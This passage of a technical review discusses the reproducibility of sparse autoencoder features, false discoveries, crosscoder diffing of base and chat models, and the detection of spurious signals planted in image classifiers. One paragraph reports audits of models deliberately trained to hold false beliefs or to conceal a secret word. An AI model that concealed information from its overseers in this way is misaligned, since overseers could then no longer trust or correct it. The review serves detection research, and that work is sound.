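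The overlap fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. These differences help explain why earlier studies reported greater stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier results of more than 90% overlap on GPT-2 came from smaller dictionaries that used ReLU.

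Latents that recurred in more runs had better explanation scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored highly. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the autoencoder from that other run might never have found the citation latent.

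In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. With this many runs, they could estimate a reappearance rate for each latent in one dictionary, defined as the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The rate averaged about 75%. Most latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the model, layer and dictionary size all differ.

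The researchers called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compensate for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which on average removed more firings in total. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance and the model's ability to predict the next word far more than removing the unstable ones did.

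The automatic descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" occurred in 4% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 predicted with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable, using only its description. Researchers can therefore learn something useful about a latent from its stability, which they can measure without labels.

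### Why recurrence cannot settle whether a feature is real

A real feature may fail to recur because the dictionary is too small to hold every real feature. If a model had a very large number of equally rare features and each run learned a random 5% of them, a feature found in one run would be missing from all eight others 66% of the time, even though every latent was correct. The synthetic experiments and the theorem about frequent features give reason to expect something like this.

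Different runs may also divide the same part of activation space in different ways. Take four directions at right angles to one another, $e_1$ to $e_4$. A second dictionary could instead use

$$\tfrac12(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4)$$

and three similar combinations with different signs, also at right angles to one another. Every latent in the first set then has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every latent in the second. None match at a threshold of 0.7, but both sets span exactly the same four-dimensional space.

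Gerasimov and colleagues think that this accounts for much of the instability they found. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one dictionary, and it worked almost equally well on another. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable ones, and the directions that best summarised them in one run also accurately summarised those of other runs. However, a subspace that large would contain around 60% of a random direction's squared length, so an overlap has to be well above that to be good evidence of a shared subspace. In an artificial model built with known features in a low-dimensional space, repeated runs recovered the space but not the individual features, so latents can fail to recur even when the features are real.

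An artefact can also recur in every run, because the runs share an objective as well as a model. In the first-letter experiments, a latent that did not activate on "short" gave a lower sparsity penalty than a correct one. If training favors that solution because of its lower penalty, it should appear in many runs. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so chance does not plausibly explain recurrence, but a shared bias in training could.

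Autoencoders can also agree because they started from the same initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders used the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 depended on this. If directions often stay close to where they started, as Korznikov and colleagues observed early in training, two autoencoders with the same initialization could resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the model.

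Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of dictionaries from many training runs, removed near duplicates, and used the most stable latents to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder, but some latents drifted towards less stable directions during that training. This suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction, and that keeping only stable latents would discard some of what the model represents.

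### The dead salmon

Another difficulty is that searching thousands of latents for one that fits a concept may find a match by chance. Neuroscientists know this problem from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found places where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

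At the usual threshold of 5%, each test where there is no real effect has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive. With 14 such independent tests, at least one false positive is more likely than not. If a researcher compared 32,768 latents with a sentiment label unrelated to any of them, about 1,640 would appear significant. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.0000015. This prevents nearly all false positives but misses many real effects that are weak.

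Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems. They gave the language model BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

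Unlike the salmon's brain, which had no information about the photographs, the random network did process the reviews. A random vector for "awful" still consistently identifies the word, so the average activation can differ between good and bad reviews. Some of the correlations may be accidents of repeated testing, but the probe's success could well be real, and correcting for the number of tests would not remove a real effect. Even a real effect would not be evidence of anything the network had learned in training.

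Méloux and colleagues suggest testing findings against randomised networks. In a simple version, researchers measure the same quantity in the trained network and in 99 random ones. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1% chance of getting the highest value. When Méloux and colleagues tested probing, a comparison with random networks eliminated some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of others.

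Méloux and colleagues regard this as a very low bar, because observations often do not determine a unique explanation. A question is *identifiable* if, given enough suitable data, only one of the permitted explanations fits best. When two explanations make the same predictions for everything the researchers measure, more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. This can happen with two dictionaries that use different directions for the same subspace. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers state which explanations they are considering, which questions those explanations have to answer and how to measure their errors, and then report how much uncertainty remains. This would make disagreements clearer, but the paper does not yet offer a general way to do it.

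### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

For the narrower problem of testing many latents against one label, statisticians already have usable methods. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one of them, *model-X knockoffs*, to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M with 32,768 latents. The aim was to find latents that carry information about sentiment while limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected latents that have no real association with the label. The procedure had four steps:

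1. Enkhbayar recorded the latents' activations on 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation.
2. He generated an artificial copy of each latent, its knockoff. The copies imitate the correlations among the real latents, but he created them without using the sentiment labels.
3. He trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables to predict sentiment, with a penalty that pushed unhelpful weights towards zero.
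4. For each latent $j$, he compared the weight of the original, $\beta_j$, with that of its copy, $\tilde\beta_j$:

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j| .$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are probably accidents. The method selects every latent with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the lowest threshold for which

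$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}\le 0.1 .$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed it. The ratio stays below 0.1 only if at most 11 latents had a value of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

The second half of that conclusion does not follow. A latent may fail because its signal is weak, or because another latent already supplies the same information, since the standard method tests what each variable adds to the others. The paper is also wrong to say that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false. The guarantee applies to the average share of false selections over many repetitions, and the share in any one list may be higher.

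The guarantee applies only if each latent and its copy are statistically interchangeable, which requires a good model of how the latents behave together. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations, but the activations of a sparse autoencoder are never negative and often exactly zero. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest value of $W_j$, was active on only 5% of the sentences, while its normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative. The classifier could treat the two differently for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the normal distribution is a stand-in, but elsewhere in the paper claims control of false discoveries whatever the underlying distribution.

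The experiment used a single random seed, so it does not show how much the list would change with a new set of copies. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training sentences, and there is no figure for new ones. Choosing the 512 most active latents did not use the labels and so should not create false discoveries, but it left out more than 98% of the dictionary, including most of the rare latents.

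Even with perfect copies, the selected latents would only be associated with sentiment. The random BERT result suggests that a network that has learned nothing could also contain such latents, and Enkhbayar notes that showing a causal role would require interventions. Knockoffs also require a label for every text, so they can help a researcher find latents that track a known concept, but they cannot test a latent whose concept nobody has labeled yet.

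## Features that seem to appear only after chat training

A comparison with random weights shows what training as a whole added to a network, but developers often want to know what one stage of training changed. They usually build a chatbot by training a *base model* to predict text of all kinds, then training it further on conversations to produce a *chat model*. A feature that exists only in the chat model would be a good candidate for something learned in chat training. Researchers have a score for identifying such features, but many high scores on its original version were artifacts of the training objective used to find the candidate features.

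### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for comparing layers and models. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run both on the same text. The crosscoder uses the two activations together to compute one strength $f_j$ for each latent, but each latent has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{B}$ for the base model and $d_j^{C}$ for the chat model. Training minimises

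$$\lVert h^{B}-\hat h^{B}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{C}-\hat h^{C}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{C}\rVert\right).$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector should have a length of zero. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{C}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{C}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert)}\right).$$

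It is 1 when the base vector is zero, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 0 when the chat vector is zero.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those shared by both models, those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet, and those specific to the base model. Each model-specific group contained between four and five thousand latents. Most of these were not immediately interpretable, and Lindsey and colleagues warned that they had cherry-picked their examples.

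### How the penalty produces a perfect score

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty, the last term of the loss, can make a feature look new when the base model already has it.

Suppose that a feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, that its latent fires with strength 1, and that $\lambda=1$. For each model, training minimises $(c-x)^2+x$, where $c$ is the true length and $x$ is the learned length. The minimum is at $x=c-0.5$, or at zero if $c$ is below 0.5. The chat vector therefore has a learned length of 0.5 and the base vector has a learned length of zero, so the crosscoder gives a relative norm of 1 instead of the true 0.8. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

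It happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it used $\sqrt{\lVert d^{B}\rVert^2+\lVert d^{C}\rVert^2}$ instead, training would shorten both vectors by the same proportion, to 0.54 and 0.21, and the relative norm would stay at 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues considered that version and recommended it only where finding model-specific features is not important. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later wrote in an Anthropic note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that adding the lengths encourages exclusive features and that the alternative does not produce them. Because the designers chose a penalty that pushes relative norms towards 0 and 1, an extreme norm is weak evidence that a feature is exclusive.

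The other artifact, *latent decoupling*, can affect a feature that is equally strong in both models. Suppose its vector has length 1 in each model and it fires with strength 2. A single latent can represent the feature, but so can two latents that fire together, one with a vector only for the base model and the other with a vector only for the chat model.

| | One shared latent | Two separate latents |
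|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | exact | exact |
| L1 penalty | $2\lambda(1+1)=4\lambda$ | $2\lambda(1+0)+2\lambda(0+1)=4\lambda$ |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |
| Relative norm | 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

The loss is the same, so training does not favor the shared latent. The pair can even have an advantage if the two models use the feature in partly different contexts. An accurate dictionary would need three latents: one for contexts where both models use the feature, one for those where only the base model does, and one for those where only the chat model does. The pair achieves the same loss with two, which frees a latent for something else. As with absorption, a dictionary can have a low sparsity penalty while misrepresenting where a feature is present.

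### Looking for the latent in the base model

Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling* to detect both artifacts. It ignores the base vector and asks how well the latent's chat vector explains each model's activations. For model $M$, it finds the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{M}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{C}-h^{M}(x_i)\rVert^2 ,$$

and then computes the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{B}/\beta_j^{C}$. A ratio near 0 means that the base model has little or nothing along this direction when the latent fires. A ratio near 1 means that the feature is about equally present in both models.

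In the example of shrinkage, the chat vector has length 0.5. If no other feature interferes, the multiplier is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the base model and 1/0.5 = 2 for the chat model. The ratio of the two is 0.4, which recovers the feature's relative strength even though the base vector is zero.

To find the cause of a high ratio, Minder and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. If the cause is shrinkage, the base model's share of the feature is in the error, because no latent reconstructs it. If the cause is decoupling, that share is in the reconstruction, because the base-only latent supplies it. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

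A high ratio is good evidence that a feature is not new, but a low ratio is weaker evidence that it is new. Latent scaling tests for the chat model's direction in the base model, so if chat training kept a feature but changed its direction, the feature can look new. This may matter in practice, because only 61% of the shared latents in one of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new contexts.

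### How many chat-only latents survived

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 latents, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise the length of a vector and so doesn't push a weak base vector to zero. BatchTopK also limits the number of active latents, which discourages splitting a feature across two latents when one would be enough.

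A latent counts as chat-only if its relative norm is at least 0.9, and as false if latent scaling gives a ratio above 0.6. The table covers Gemma and four other pairs of models, including two in which developers trained a model further on medical text or reasoning.

| Later model in the pair | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
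| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The number of latents that survive depends heavily on the threshold. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 982 latents had ratios below 0.6, 201 had ratios below 0.4, and 13 had ratios below 0.2. Explained variance was little help in detecting the problem, since it was similar for the L1 crosscoder (85%) and BatchTopK (88%).

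The same artifacts appeared in a smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same Gemma models for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to its 265 chat-only latents, the error ratios were even higher than in their own crosscoder, which suggests a lot of shrinkage. Decoupling seems to have been less common. About 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covered the middle 95% of shared latents.

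In their own L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, as decoupling would produce. But in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in how the two models use a concept.

Both artifacts can produce a relative norm of 1, the highest possible score, so no real chat feature can rank above them. Minder and colleagues describe five interpretable latents from the L1 crosscoder, including one for questions about Gemma itself and one for requests beyond the model's knowledge. These ranked between 1,963rd and 3,143rd of the 3,176 chat-only latents by relative norm, but four of them were among the 100 with the lowest error ratios. Keeping only the 1,000 latents with the most extreme relative norms would have removed all five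 and kept many of the artifacts, even though a stricter cutoff normally makes a selection more reliable.

Tests on synthetic features did not always reveal this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial activations for two models from features that were either shared or exclusive to one model. The relative norms from an L1 crosscoder fell into the same three groups as in real models, and the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. They then drew all features from a common pool and varied how often each one fired in both models at once. Features that rarely did so came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, although both models had them. The metric worked when every planted feature was clearly shared or exclusive, but not when the same feature could fire independently in each model.

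### Which latents were interpretable

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were highly interpretable. One fired on "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" but not when "Texas" was replaced with "Paris", and it seems to detect false statements by the user. Another fired about three and a half times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" Others responded to jokes, requests for a summary, the length of answer the user wanted, or questions for which the model lacked information. Several were connected to refusals but had different triggers, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks based on stereotypes.

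Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal latents by adding their vectors to the chat model's activations for the question "How do I make cheese?" With one, the model began by refusing to provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the other, it began with a warning about harmful stereotypes. Both times, it then helped with making cheese. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that chat training created them.

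Tests of automatic descriptions were consistent with the latent scaling results. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two artifacts had clearly lower detection scores, while those least affected scored about as well as BatchTopK latents. This test was harder than the usual version because the non-firing passages were close in meaning to the firing ones.

### Turning base activations into chat activations

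To test whether the latents matter for chat behaviour, Minder and colleagues took an activation from the base model and added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, $\sum_j f_j d_j^{C}$. They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. If the latents capture what chat training changed, adding them should reduce the divergence.

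They used 512 conversations and looked separately at nine tokens near the start of each reply, where the two models differ most. Adding all latents reduced the divergence on these tokens by 78% in both crosscoders. They then ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Latent scaling did identify the important L1 latents, and the top half by that ranking came close to BatchTopK's result on these tokens.

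This evidence from the model's output supports latent scaling, but the test measures how much of the difference a latent explains, not whether the feature is new. In the shrinkage example, the base model already has the feature at 0.4. Adding the latent's contribution of 0.5 gives 0.9, close to the chat model's 1, so the latent would look useful even though the feature isn't new. A split feature would do worse, because the base model already has it at full strength and adding it again would roughly double it.

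Both crosscoders also missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole replies, their full dictionaries reduced the divergence by 59%, and the part of the chat activations that they failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. Many of the changes seem to occur at the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on these markers. Replacing the base activations with chat activations only at these positions reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

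### What BatchTopK crosscoders miss

BatchTopK removed most of the false discoveries but tends to miss real differences, because it favors shared latents. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is selected over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. To remove this bias, they tried selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, so it did not find more genuine ones.

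The standard cutoff on relative norm is also conservative. For Gemma, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had latent-scaling ratios below 0.2, but only 134 had a relative norm of at least 0.9, so the cutoff left out more than half of the 301. For the medical model, no latents met the cutoff, although 13 had ratios below 0.2. The medical model's row in the table therefore shows no false discoveries, but this isn't evidence that the metric worked.

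Three of the researchers later questioned whether crosscoders were needed. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the chat and base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. With a dictionary of only 2,304 latents, it still closed 82%. The researchers caution that such methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the correct differences, and they recommend tests on models with known changes.

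BatchTopK also left some false discoveries when researchers compared models from different families. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and selected the 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms for each model. On the scale that Minder and colleagues use, these norms averaged about 0.94 and 0.10, close to or beyond the usual cutoffs. They then trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to transfer each latent's vector, and steered both models with the result. Claude rated many of the tested latents as having nearly the same effect in both models, which is evidence that those latents were not exclusive to one model.

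Their alternative reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's vectors there at zero. In a synthetic test with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false ones. The relative norm can't serve as a check in this design, because every latent in a reserved part has an extreme norm whatever it represents.

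In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that Dumas and colleagues had called for. They used ten models that developers had trained to have a narrow, known change, such as a false belief or a secret word to conceal. Standard crosscoders tended to miss these changes, because such changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, which only latents outside the shared part of the dictionary could reduce. For each model, they steered with the three of these latents that had the most extreme relative norms. They report that this reliably found latents that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the text used to create the change, where it was available. This should make the task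 easier, although they say that leaving the text out made no qualitative difference. Explained variance was typically within one or two percentage points of that of standard crosscoders, so it would not have shown which method had found the known change.

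## Image classifiers with planted flaws that the user may not know about

When Kassem and colleagues searched models for a planted change, they knew what the change was. People who check a model before deployment usually don't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Experiments on image classifiers have tested both situations by planting a flaw and varying what the user knows about it. Most date from 2022 to 2024 and use convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, so their success rates apply to the tools and models of that time.

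### Planting a flaw and verifying it

A *spurious signal* is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For instance, one classifier for hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that produced the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such signals in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, which for the hand X-rays was the pre-puberty class.

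A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so they measured its reliance directly. For a signal that goes with class $j$, the *spurious score* is

$$P\big(f(x\text{ with the signal})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for an image $x$ without the signal. If adding the tag to 200 X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score uses only images and predictions, so it provides an answer key that doesn't depend on the explanation methods under test.

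### Measuring detection with and without knowledge of the signal

An explanation method should highlight the tag if the model relies on it and should not highlight it if the model ignores it. However, a user who doesn't know about the tag may never apply the method to an image that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues defined a measure for each of these three concerns. Each measure compares two explanations and returns their similarity.

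| Measure | One explanation | Compared with | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection (K-SSD) | spurious model, image with the signal | an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | the method finds a signal that the user already suspects |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | spurious model, ordinary image | normal model, ordinary image | the user is unlikely to notice a problem |
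| False alarm (FAM) | normal model, image with the signal | spurious model, image with the signal | the user may suspect a sound model |

The cause-for-concern measure uses only images without the signal because a user who doesn't know about the tag can't deliberately choose images that show it. Any warning has to come from the explanations of ordinary images. This assumption is pessimistic, since the user may come across tagged images by accident. If 1% of the available images have a tag, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one. The user would still have to notice that the explanation highlights the tag and suspect that this is a mistake.

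### Results for three kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* methods produce saliency maps, the highlighted images that Olah and Jermyn cited as a cautionary example. Adebayo and colleagues tested four of these methods and compared the maps by structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical. Their rule of thumb was that 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

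| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

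All four methods located the tag when the image contained it and gave similar results for the stripes, but none reliably marked the blurred background. This difference may be less certain than it looks, because another table in the appendix lists values of 0.49–0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on the blur.

A map that highlights the tag is also weak evidence that the model relies on it. In the dog task, the plain gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. A tag may stand out in these maps because it is a small object with sharp edges, whether or not the model relies on it.

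Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that saliency maps do not reveal an unknown tag. The results for Guided Backprop fit this conclusion, since its maps looked much the same for spurious and normal models. Earlier work had also found that methods of this type depend little on a network's later layers. But the other three methods had similarities of 0.35–0.39, which are weak by the rule of thumb, so their maps of ordinary images did differ between the two kinds of model. That difference may have nothing to do with the tag, because two normal models trained from different random starts might differ just as much. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the measure whether the maps contain any warning of the tag.

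*Concept activation* tests whether a model's decision is sensitive to a concept that the user names. The method they used, TCAV, trains a linear probe to recognise the concept. The probe's weights give a direction $\theta_c$, and the sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

$$\nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot\theta_c ,$$

which measures how much the class score $f_k$ rises when the activations $h$ move a little in that direction. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, significance tests revealed the reliance, but they did not reveal it for the blur. With the six clinical concepts alone, the tests found no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the signals. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms than saliency maps, but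 it can only confirm a suspicion.

A related method, ACE, avoids this by cutting images into segments and treating groups of segments as candidate concepts. In a trial on images containing the signals, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes and blur.

*Training-point ranking* ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one test image would change if a given training image had more weight in training. When the test image contained the signal, a larger share of the top-ranked training images also contained it for spurious models than for normal ones. With ordinary test images, the rankings could not be used to distinguish the two kinds of model. A standard quality check for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's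 class. This share increased in spurious models, so the check could make a spurious model look more trustworthy.

### Telling only half of the users

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The table gives median ratings.

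| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (saliency map) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that knew about the signals and saw concept scores for a spurious model had a median below the midpoint. The researchers conclude that no method was effective for uninformed users, because none led these users to reject a spurious model.

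The ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Uninformed users who saw no explanation gave both models a 4, whereas those who saw saliency maps or concept scores gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious one a 3. Adebayo and colleagues report that the lower ratings are statistically significant. These explanations seem to have made people less confident in the spurious model without convincing them that it was defective. Users who saw influential training images lowered their ratings of both models equally, which looks more like general caution than detection of the flaw.

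Knowing about possible signals was also not enough, since informed users without explanations still gave the spurious model a rating of 4. The study does not separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with a control for this, in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

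### A trained classifier in place of the user

People may miss a flaw because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because the trace is there but people can't see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the user with a second classifier. This classifier receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. The *Explainer Divergence Score* is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

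For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image), Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

The score has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, the lowest average loss that a classifier can reach, in bits, is

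$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\text{JS}} ,$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. If spurious and clean models give identical explanations, the divergence is 0 and the loss is one full bit. If their explanations never overlap, the divergence is 1 and the loss is 0. In practice, the trained classifiers were seldom good enough for their loss to approximate this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

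| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Saliency map, unaffected images only | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

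(dSprites and 3dshapes are the two collections of pictures. "Unaffected" images contain no signal and belong to classes that the signal never accompanied.)

Every method scored above 0.5, even on unaffected images. On 3dshapes, the classifier recognised spurious models almost perfectly from their saliency maps, though Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious clue in those maps. They conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about unknown signals in a form people cannot perceive.

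The earlier measures reflect this information poorly. For the square on 3dshapes, the cause-for-concern measure was 0.83, which should mean that a user has little chance of noticing anything, yet the classifier was always right. In another test, which used synthetic saliency maps, known signal detection was 1.000 for ideal maps and 0.965 for pure noise, while the divergence scores were 0.82 and 0.51. Two maps can have high structural similarity simply because both are mostly empty.

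The two teams appear to contradict each other because they mean different things by "unknown". Adebayo's uninformed users had to judge a model without examples of the flaw. The classifier in the later study never received a description of the square, but it learned from explanations of 140 models, labeled by whether each relied on it. Producing those models requires planting the square, so somebody must already know about it. Training the classifier on models with the square and testing it on models with the stripe would be closer to an engineer's situation.

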